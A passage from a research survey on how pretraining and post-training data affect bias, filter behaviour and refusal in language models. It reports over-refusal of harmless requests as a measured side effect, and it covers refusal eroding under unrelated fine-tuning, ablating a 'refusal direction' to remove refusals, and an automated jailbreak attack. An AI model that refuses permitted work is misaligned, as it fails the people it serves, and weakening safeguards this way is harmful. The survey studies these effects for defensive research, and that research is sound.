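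Adding gender-reversed sentences and adding random duplicates both slowed learning at first. The reversed sentences clearly reduced bias, while the duplicates reduced it only a little, so the benefit came mainly from the new gender balance, not from repeating text. The researchers repeated this experiment with four seeds, so its result is better established than their result on toxicity.

Rewriting the corpus with a language model reduced bias more than reversed copies did, and performance rose slightly. The model rewrote short passages, changing the gender or race of the people in them at random. It altered 85% of the passages, nearly always by changing gender; race accounted for only 5.9 of those 85 percentage points. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that bias fell further because the rewritten text was more varied and covered more attributes, but the additional attributes may not explain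 much, since so few changes involved race. They also suggest that performance may have improved because the rewriting tidied up badly written sentences.

Both methods reduced bias without targeting toxic sentences, so much of a model's bias must come from ordinary text, in which some people appear more often than others or in different roles.

### Partisan sources and whose abuse a detector misses

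In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether political sources affect bias even without hateful text. They collected news articles and Reddit posts from the political left, centre and right, and used a classifier to remove potentially hateful content. They then further pretrained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each of the six collections.

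The measure of the models' politics was the political compass test, which has 62 statements on social and economic issues. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Further training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were much smaller, and even training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

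The researchers then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and its four left- and right-leaning versions to detect hate speech. On examples grouped by the target's identity, all five had nearly the same overall accuracy, between 88.3% and 88.8% with hateful and harmless examples weighted equally. The differences were larger for hate speech against particular groups. The table shows each partisan model's detection score out of 100.

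| Target of the hate speech | Left-wing news | Left-wing Reddit | Right-wing news | Right-wing Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
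| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning models scored higher than both right-leaning ones on hate speech against six of the first seven groups, all except Jews. The average gap was largest for Latino people (1.6 points), Black people (1.5) and LGBTQ+ people (1.4). In one example, the left-leaning models caught a post that attacked support for "race mixing with asians", which the right-leaning ones missed. In another, the right-leaning models caught a crude joke about priests that the left-leaning ones missed.

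The evidence that right-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against majority groups is weaker. Feng and colleagues say that these models tend to do better for men and white people. Both right-leaning models scored higher than the left-leaning ones for white people. For men, the model trained on right-wing news had the best score of the four, but the one trained on right-wing Reddit had the worst, more than three points lower. A gap that large between two right-leaning models suggests that it also matters whether the text came from news or Reddit, or that the scores for individual groups are noisy. The paper gives margins of error for overall scores but not for individual groups.

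The comparison by group also leaves out the original RoBERTa, so we can't tell whether left-wing text improved the detection of hate speech against minorities or right-wing text weakened it. The researchers didn't build detectors from the models trained on centrist text either. Those detectors would have shown how much of the difference came from the text's politics and how much from further training on news or Reddit of any kind.

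Even with these gaps, the experiment is evidence that a source can affect which groups a model protects, even after a filter has removed the source's hateful posts. This may be because writers on each side discuss different forms of prejudice, and a model learns to recognise the forms its sources discuss. The overall score would not reveal this uneven protection, because gains for some groups cancel losses for others.

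Feng and colleagues propose combining the partisan models into one detector, which was 90.2% accurate, compared with 88.8% for the best single model. But combining several models usually improves accuracy whatever their politics. Feng and colleagues compared the combination only with single models, so a group of equally varied non-partisan models might have done as well.

The experiment took pretrained models and trained them further on partisan text. Removing a partisan source from the original corpus could have a smaller effect, because the model would still learn about the same issues from many other pages.

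### Whose names do filters remove?

A toxicity filter can also change the balance of the training text by removing harmless writing about gay and queer people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives examples of harmless model-written sentences about these groups that received high toxicity scores from Perspective API. A cheerful anniversary greeting scored 0.89, a travel recommendation for a gay and lesbian weekend break scored 0.80, and a sentence about a proud and articulate member of the LGBT community scored 0.52. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove training documents that received any of these scores.

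These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured the effects of seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified named people, looked up their gender and origin in the Wikidata database, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and members of minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

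Five of the filters look for harmful text: C4's word list, a list of slurs from the Hatebase project, Perspective API, and the classifiers used for the Pile and for Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. The other two are quality filters, which keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or Reddit-linked web pages. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
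|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Pile classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality (Reddit-linked pages) | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

C4's word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, and the Pile and Dolma classifiers showed even larger relative gaps. For Perspective API, the difference between Western women and the other groups was only about four mentions per sample, too few to conclude much from. Origin mattered less than gender, and only the Hatebase list removed mentions of post-colonial people of both genders more often than mentions of Western people.

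However, these large relative differences barely changed how much of the text was about women. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and, by calculation from these figures, 21.2% after C4's word list was applied. The quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages raised their share to 24.7%. In the BabyLM experiment, it took a change from twice as many male words as female ones to equal numbers to produce a clear fall in bias, so a change of 0.3 percentage points is unlikely to have a visible effect on such a test through the number of mentions alone.

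The effect of C4's list could be larger, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences with a listed word, whereas the makers of C4 dropped the whole document. It also matters which mentions the filters for harmful text remove. The 2025 version of the study (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) lists the occupations of the people whose mentions were removed. For Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, the occupation of model was also over-represented among the removed mentions.

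Part of the gender gap therefore comes from removing pornography, which C4's list was presumably meant to do. A developer may reasonably accept that loss. The Hatebase list is harder to defend because its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

The quality filters did little to remove harmful text. The one based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those another filter had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common in the remaining text. This fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that quality filters increase toxic generation.

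### Flagged mentions of transgender people and women

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* extends this work from named people to words for gender identities and nationalities, again using text from Common Crawl. The researchers took 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, and calculated how often each filter flagged sentences about each group. Among these sentences, C4's word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men.

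These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not measure how likely a filter is to remove a sentence about a group. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and C4's list flags 100 sentences about each. Other filters flag a further 100 sentences about the first group but only 25 about the second. Among flagged sentences, the list's share is 50% for the first group and 80% for the second, even though it flagged 1% of all sentences about each group. To compare the risk of removal, the researchers would also need to count mentions of each group in the sentences that passed every filter.

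The filters' results also differed for transgender people. The Hatebase list flagged 3.5% of the sentences about them and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, and the Dolma classifier showed a small difference in the same direction. The audit's conclusion that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often is therefore too broad.

Its most extreme result is that C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the set's sentences that mentioned Central America. Three guardrails (models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs) also flagged most of these sentences. The list consists largely of sexual terms, so many of the sentences may come from sexual advertising. If so, the figure reflects where the region's name appears on the web more than how filters treat ordinary writing about it.

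To compare the systems with human judgement, the researchers asked two linguistics students to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because filters and guardrails disagreed on them, so this is not the error rate for all flagged text. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions. The reasons they gave for keeping sentences included first-person testimony and the representation of a racial group, both of which a model might need to describe people fairly.

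### Loss of skill in minority language

Both studies of filters measured what the filters would remove from the data, but neither trained a model on what remained. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, did measure changes in a model, but they changed its behaviour after pretraining. They applied four methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019. One fine-tuned it on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, two adjusted its predictions as it generated text, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

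The researchers then measured how well the treated models predicted harmless tweets. One set contained pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Another set mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They excluded the fourth method because it chooses among finished continuations and doesn't change the model's predictions.

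Perplexity rises as a model gives lower probability to a text, and it doubles when each token becomes half as probable on average. One method that adjusts predictions raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. The average token therefore kept about 48% of its former probability in the first set and 23% in the second.

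The gap between dialects grew with the strength of the treatment. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. With the strongest setting of the other method that adjusts predictions, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting would make a model nearly useless for the dialect, but milder settings also widened the gap.

Xu and colleagues also asked human raters to compare the treated models' continuations with those of the original, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. The treated models wrote less toxic text, but when the prompt was in African-American English they did worse on topic, fluency and style, and in particular tended to change the subject.

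Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Raters who don't know African-American English may mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments often mention minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the groups' names as signs of toxicity. A pretraining data filter trained on similar labels could make the same mistakes and remove harmless text by and about these groups.

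Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is the closest of the four methods to filtering a corpus, but it changes two things at once. It leaves out comments labelled toxic, and it trains the model on a lot of text from comment sections, which differ from Twitter in style and possibly in dialect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this change of source may explain some of the general loss of performance. It may also have hurt performance on African-American English more than on White-Aligned English. Fine-tuning a second model on the same number of unfiltered comments would show how much of the gap between dialects comes from the filtering.

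## Which training data makes a model refuse harmful requests?

Models learn refusal most directly from example conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and developers usually add these in post-training. Pretraining data also influences whether a base model already refuses some requests, and how much refusal survives when a developer later trains the finished assistant on something unrelated. Researchers who remove data to study refusal therefore have to specify which training stage they change and when they measure the result. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared base models that differed widely in how often they completed harmful prompts. After the same safety post-training, all of them complied with hardly any harmful requests, but the differences returned after a little further training on school mathematics.

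### Refusal in base models

Models can refuse harmful requests before post-training, although researchers have often assumed that they acquire refusal only at that stage. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). Each model received 100 harmful requests, laid out as a user's message with space for an assistant's reply. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their post-trained versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

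One possible source of these refusals is text from earlier chatbots. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online since its release in November 2022, and any later web crawl will contain some of them. LLaMA 1 provides a partial check because its pretraining data is older than ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts.

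The transcripts may still affect how a model refuses. Many replies from Qwen and Gemma resembled those of a finished assistant, while LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt refusals. The researchers looked for a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations of Qwen and Gemma nearly eliminated their refusals, but it did not work on LLaMA 1. The researchers suggest leaked transcripts as one explanation, but note that LLaMA 1 is also less capable than the newer models and was pretrained with older methods.

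Readers of the post also cautioned that the newer models may not be pure base models. Qwen 2's developers put instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models into its pretraining corpus, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of the corpus for Gemma 2. Either practice could encourage refusal without any leaked transcripts.

The discussion below the post also includes a result for Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, which predates ChatGPT. With a bare prompt, Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a chat with a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Pythia had evidently learned from its training data that polite assistants turn down some requests, and the prompt determined how much this affected its replies. One participant's best guess is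 that it learned this from ordinary text such as forum replies in which people apologise for being unable to help.

This evidence comes from comparing models that differ in size, developer and training method as well as in their exposure to chatbot transcripts. A proper ablation would train two otherwise identical models on a recent web crawl, one with the chatbot transcripts and one without.

### Filtering, rewriting and adding refusals

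Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of a web corpus. They rated documents from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores. One version contained only documents that scored 0. The next version added documents that scored 1 to 3, which the language model Llama-3.1-8B had rewritten to keep the information but explain what was harmful about it. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child.

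The researchers turned the worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They then had Llama turn those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics of the requests. They call these articles "moral education".

Every model received the same post-training, which included examples of refusal, and then further training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after both stages.

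| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests (%) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 | |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8 | +5.0 |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6 | −10.2 |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | −8.5 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 | −5.1 |

Filtering alone made the models comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. This agrees with the 4chan experiments, in which models trained on some toxic text were easier to make polite. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, because the classifiers scored them above 0. The paper also doesn't estimate how much the result would vary between training runs.

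The refusal dialogues reduced compliance by 8.5 points, even though every model was trained on refusals again in post-training, and rewriting reduced it by more. Moral education brought the smallest gain of the three by Maini and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as the largest. It was added last, when there was less compliance left to reduce, and its articles retold the refusal dialogues already in the corpus. It might have done more if it had been added first. To measure each dataset's separate contribution, the researchers would have had to train models on other combinations.

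The additions may also all reduce compliance for a reason that has little to do with their content. Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote them, is an assistant with safety training, so a model that learns from its text may pick up some of its caution. If so, harmless documents rewritten by Llama would also reduce compliance, at least a little. Maini and colleagues did not train a model on such documents.

The additions seem to have had few side effects. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with unfiltered data and 42.9% with every addition, although the score on mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the models with safety pretraining did not refuse more often than the standard model.

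### Labelling unsafe text

Maini and colleagues also tried keeping unsafe passages in the corpus and marking them as unsafe. They inserted a special marker at random positions in each such passage, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the marker where text is unsafe, and a procedure called SafeBeam can then use these predictions as the model writes. At each step, SafeBeam considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and chooses among the rest by their ordinary probability.

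When pretraining included labels, compliance after the mathematics training was about 8%. When the researchers used ordinary pretraining and introduced the marker only during post-training, compliance was about 30%. They conclude that labels have a lasting effect only if they are introduced early.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of early labelling. The model with labels in pretraining was also trained on the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education, which had brought compliance down to 20% without labels, so the labels would account for about 12 of the 22 points. Some of those 12 may come from SafeBeam, which acts while the model writes and is not part of the training data. Labelling also returns unsafe text to the corpus, and the 4chan results suggest that this alone could help. Training a model on the same passages without labels would show how much the labels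 add.

### When should safety data enter pretraining?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same datasets to study timing. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten documents and refusals to the safe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Another model trained only on safe text throughout. They ran the experiment with and without labels.

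With ordinary sampling, the safest base models started receiving the safety data after 20% or 60% of training. The model that never received it was the least safe, which supports the earlier finding that filtering alone does not help. After the further training on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the best result. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best, probably because SafeBeam needs the model to reliably associate the marker with unsafe text, and longer exposure strengthens that association.

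Sam and colleagues also tested an automated attack that adds text to a request to make the model comply. With ordinary sampling, the attack's success did not visibly depend on when the model started receiving safety data. With SafeBeam, the models that started receiving it after 20% or 60% of training resisted best. The best time to introduce safety data depends on how the developer samples from the model and what they want to defend against.

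Adding safety data earlier in training did not increase over-refusal under ordinary sampling. Models that had safety data from the start or after 20% of training complied with harmless instructions slightly more often than the others. But with SafeBeam, models that had safety data earlier refused these instructions slightly more often.

The experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. A model that starts seeing safety data 60% of the way through training sees less than half as much of it as one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues respond that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. But a moderate amount could be best regardless of timing, just as a moderate share of 4chan posts was best for steering. Giving each model the same number of safety tokens in different parts of training would settle this.

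All three versions trained with safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore compares starting times and does not show what happens if a model sees safety data only early in pretraining.

### The last 500 million tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether it matters what text a model is trained on last. They started with an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They then trained six versions of it on another 500 million tokens each, about 1% of what the model had already processed. The versions differed only in this final text, which consisted of ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms for AI systems, or safety text. The safety text contained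 descriptions of harmful requests, draft unsafe answers to them, and criticisms or revisions of those drafts.

All versions then had the same supervised fine-tuning, on 100,000 examples that included some refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset that does not target safety. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal each version lost during DPO. If $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, the erosion for version $c$ is

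$$E(c) = R_{\text{before DPO}}(c) - R_{\text{after DPO}}(c)$$

and the protection that a final window gives, relative to web text, is

$$P(c) = E(\text{web}) - E(c)$$

Measuring the drop in refusal rate instead of the final rate prevents a version from looking more robust just because it started higher. After fine-tuning, the web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2%, so the safety version did not start higher. The table shows how many percentage points each version's refusal rate fell during DPO, and includes a model that went straight from the 49-billion-token point to fine-tuning.

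| Test | No final window | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety text gave an average protection of 8.2 points, about two thirds of which came from XSTest. On AdvBench the protection was only 3.3 points. In a separate check, it was 3.1 points when a search for stock phrases identified the refusals, but 1.4 points when a trained classifier did.

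#### Repetition and test overlap

The safety corpus contained only 219 million distinct tokens, so filling the window took about 2.3 passes through it, while the web text was not repeated. To test whether repetition caused the protection, Lu and colleagues trained another version on a single pass through the safety corpus and repeated the rest of the process. It lost 7.9 points on AdvBench and 35.3 on XSTest, close to the 7.2 and 35.7 for the repeated corpus in the same set of runs, and well below the 11.8 and 51.2 for web text. Repetition is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though the single pass was less than half as long as the web window. The shorter window should, if anything, have been a disadvantage, since the model with no final window lost the most refusal.

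Some of the test requests also appeared in the sources of the safety text. Lu and colleagues found 196 of BeaverTails' 1,000 requests there, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from XSTest. The table above leaves out all of these. The remaining BeaverTails requests come from the same collection and may still resemble the training text, so AdvBench and XSTest are better evidence.

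Lu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, DPO and testing with three random seeds, but each version's final window appears to come from a single run. In a partial repetition on Pythia, another one-billion-parameter model, refusal fell by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 points after safety text, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

#### Content and order

The text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so refusal phrases do not seem to be what protects a model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from working through harmful scenarios and criticisms of bad answers. Maini and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since rewritten documents reduced compliance more than refusal dialogues did, but neither study tested it separately from other features of the data.

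The synthetic educational text also protected refusal on XSTest and BeaverTails, though barely on AdvBench. After DPO, the version trained with this text had an overall refusal rate that was not significantly different from the safety version's. So text that is not about safety can sometimes have a similar effect to safety text, but nobody has identified why.

The order of the training data made a large difference. Lu and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The version trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on AdvBench and 34.8 on XSTest. The version trained on the web text last lost 12.7 and 50.7 points, about as much as a model never trained on the safety text. This is compatible with the timing study, where every model given safety data was still training on it when pretraining ended.

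The effect also appeared in a very different kind of post-training, in which Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the web and safety versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached an accuracy of about 59%, but during this training refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version.

#### Limits of the final-window effect

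The protection faded as the final window became a smaller part of pretraining. A window of 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. Four trillion tokens is closer to the scale of a modern model. A window of 1% at that scale would be 40 billion tokens, more than 180 times the distinct text in the safety corpus, and whether it would protect such a model is unknown.

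The safety version also continued to refuse harmless requests. It retained 13.5 points more refusal than the web version on safe requests that sound dangerous, and 11.3 points more on a matching set of toxic requests. A classifier that rated the harmfulness of the answers found at most a weak difference between the two versions. The safety text therefore preserved refusal in general without making the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones. On Pythia, however, over-refusal was the same for both versions, so this side effect does not always occur.

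### What post-training data contributes

These experiments changed the pretraining data and kept the refusal examples in post-training fixed, so they provide little evidence about which of those examples matter. They do show how much post-training as a whole can change the refusal rate. The version of OLMo with no final window refused 87.6% of harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning. DPO on data chosen to make answers more helpful then lowered that rate by 38 points. In the study by Maini and colleagues, training on mathematics nearly quadrupled the rate at which the ordinary model complied with harmful requests. A finished model's refusal rate therefore depends on all the data that follows its refusal examples, including data unrelated to safety.

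A direct ablation would remove only the safety examples from post-training, replace them with the same number of general instructions, and test the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. None of these studies did this. Maini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Bianchi and colleagues instead added safety examples to fine-tuning data, which made models safer without making them less capable.

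The replacement data would also need to be chosen carefully, because if the safety examples are the only ones in which the assistant declines a request, removing them also removes any examples of declining requests the model cannot fulfil. Training a third model with examples of refusing impossible requests but not harmful ones would show whether a model needs examples about harm to refuse harmful requests or can generalize from other refusals.

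### Losing knowledge is different from refusing

A developer might hope to make refusal unnecessary by removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data. Anthropic tried removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove such documents and drew replacements from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples.

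The filter lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter reduced the model's margin above chance by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

This result concerns the model's knowledge, which is separate from whether it refuses. A model that had lost all of the relevant knowledge would still answer every question and score 25% by guessing. In a conversation, it would give a confident but useless reply. A model that had learned to refuse would decline to answer, even though it might have all of the relevant knowledge.

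The difference matters most when a user supplies the missing information. Rathi and Radford point out that in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, whereas post-training safeguards were robust to this. Filtering out a fact does not teach a model to refuse when a user provides it. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend using both filtering and refusal. This raises the question of whether a filtered model can learn to refuse.

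### Can a model refuse what it has never read?

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared document filtering, which drops a whole document if it is mainly medical, with token filtering, which drops only the medical words and phrases. For example, if a news report about a war included two sentences on an outbreak of disease, a document filter would probably keep the whole report, while a token filter would remove the medical parts of those sentences.

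They filtered tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. If $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

so medical tokens can help the model predict what comes after them, but contribute nothing to the loss themselves. With token removal, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read it at all.

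Token filtering removed medical ability more thoroughly than document filtering. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need about a thirtieth of the computation used for the document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth of that used for the token-filtered model. Models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, with no visible loss in other subjects.

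#### Teaching filtered models to refuse medical questions

Rathi and Radford then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The medical questions came from a collection of common health searches, and the ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They tested each model on questions it had not seen, with three random seeds.

| Pretraining data | Refusal of medical questions | Refusal of ordinary questions |
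|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked | Slightly below the baseline | Very low |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly above its rate for ordinary questions | High |

The model trained on the least medical text learned to refuse medical questions best. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that medical words are unfamiliar to filtered models, which also helps the models recognise them. The model only has to learn to refuse when a question contains unfamiliar words. The weaker result for masking fits this explanation, because the words were still in that model's training context and it could learn something about their meaning.

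This explanation fits document filtering less well. The document-filtered model was still trained on medical words in documents about other subjects, so those words would not have been new to it. They were not new to the unfiltered model either, yet it learned the task better. Perhaps partial exposure is the worst case for this kind of training, because the model has seen too little medicine to recognise it as a subject, but enough that it is no longer unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford did not test this.

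Refusal training also included some medical questions for every model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to refuse a subject missing from its pretraining after training on examples of what to refuse, but not that it would refuse without such examples.

#### What unfamiliarity cannot do

A model that refuses because words are unfamiliar cannot make fine distinctions among them. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology from infectious disease, and these worked poorly on models trained on filtered data, although these models could still tell medical text from other text. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all the subjects the filter removed, but not to refuse one and discuss another.

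A model that refuses questions about unfamiliar topics may be acceptable when the aim is to withhold dangerous knowledge. If a filter removes only the hazardous part of biology from the training data, the model will refuse roughly the right questions, but if the filter is too broad, it will also refuse harmless questions about the other material that was removed.

Toxic requests are harder for a filtered model to refuse, as they are to recognize, because they use mostly familiar words. To refuse a request for a cruel message to a classmate, the model would need some idea of cruelty, and filtering removes many of the examples it could learn from. This might explain why filtering alone made Maini and colleagues' models comply with more harmful requests, while removing medical tokens made refusal easier to teach.

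The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Maini and colleagues tested their models after training on mathematics, using a mix of requests for abuse and requests for dangerous information. A simple check would be to report the results for the two kinds of request separately. If Rathi and Radford are right, a model pretrained only on safe text should be worse than one pretrained on unfiltered text at learning to refuse requests for abuse, but no worse at learning to refuse questions about a technical subject that the filter removed completely.

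## Can a source's influence be estimated without retraining?

The experiments described so far mostly needed a new training run for every change to the data. Isonuma and Titov's method, UnTrac, instead makes a finished model forget one source at a time. In a small test against real retraining, its estimates for toxic text agreed only moderately with the true influences, but they were more accurate than older methods' estimates.

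### Why retraining for every source is expensive

Removing each of eight sources in turn takes nine training runs, including one on the full corpus. Testing every pair for joint effects would take another 28, and repeating the runs with different random seeds multiplies the total.

Measuring influence by retraining can take thousands of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024. The researchers trained the small language model GPT-2 once on the full set and once without each of the 50 examples, then repeated this with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. A whole source has a larger effect than a single example and should need fewer repetitions, but each run on a real corpus takes far more compute. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), researchers therefore often check their estimates against small substitute models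 or subsets of the data.

### Unlearning a source

Training uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Ordinary training moves the parameters against the gradient, so that the loss falls. UnTrac moves them along it, which makes the source's text less probable. If $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before step $i$, $z_i$ a batch of text from the source and $\eta_i$ the step size, the update is

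$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \eta_i \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta_{i-1})$$

After $T$ steps, UnTrac compares the loss on the test texts with the loss before unlearning:

$$I_{\text{UnTrac}}(Z', Z) = \sum_j \left[ L(z'_j, \theta_T) - L(z'_j, \theta_0) \right]$$

This is the earlier definition of influence with the unlearned model $\theta_T$ in place of the retrained model $\theta_{-Z}$. A positive value again means the source helped the model predict the test texts.

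Isonuma and Titov worried that unlearning might do damage that retraining would not. For instance, a model that unlearns a task with numerical answers might stop giving numerical answers to any question. They tested this by fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter model on four small tasks. Two resembled the test task and two did not. Within each pair, only one used the test's answer format. UnTrac correctly rated both related tasks as more influential than both unrelated ones, in each of two sets of tasks. Two older methods, GradCos and TracIn, did too, so this test does little to distinguish UnTrac from them.

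### The reversed version and older estimates

UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for every source. The reversed version, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test texts instead and measures how much the loss rises on each source, so one unlearning run covers all the sources.

The reversal works because, for a small step, the change in loss is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters. One step of unlearning on source batch $z_i$ therefore changes the loss on test batch $z'_j$ by about

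$$\eta_i \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta)^\top \nabla_\theta L(z'_j, \theta)$$

The order of the two gradients doesn't affect their product, so unlearning the test batch and measuring the loss on the source gives the same answer. In a model with two parameters, suppose the source's gradient is (3, 1) and the test batch's is (2, −1). Their dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so with a step size of 0.01, unlearning either one raises the loss on the other by about 0.05. Over many steps the two methods' results diverge, because each method recomputes its gradients on a different, increasingly damaged model.

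Several older methods use the same product or a variant of it:

- GradDot takes the product once, at the finished model.
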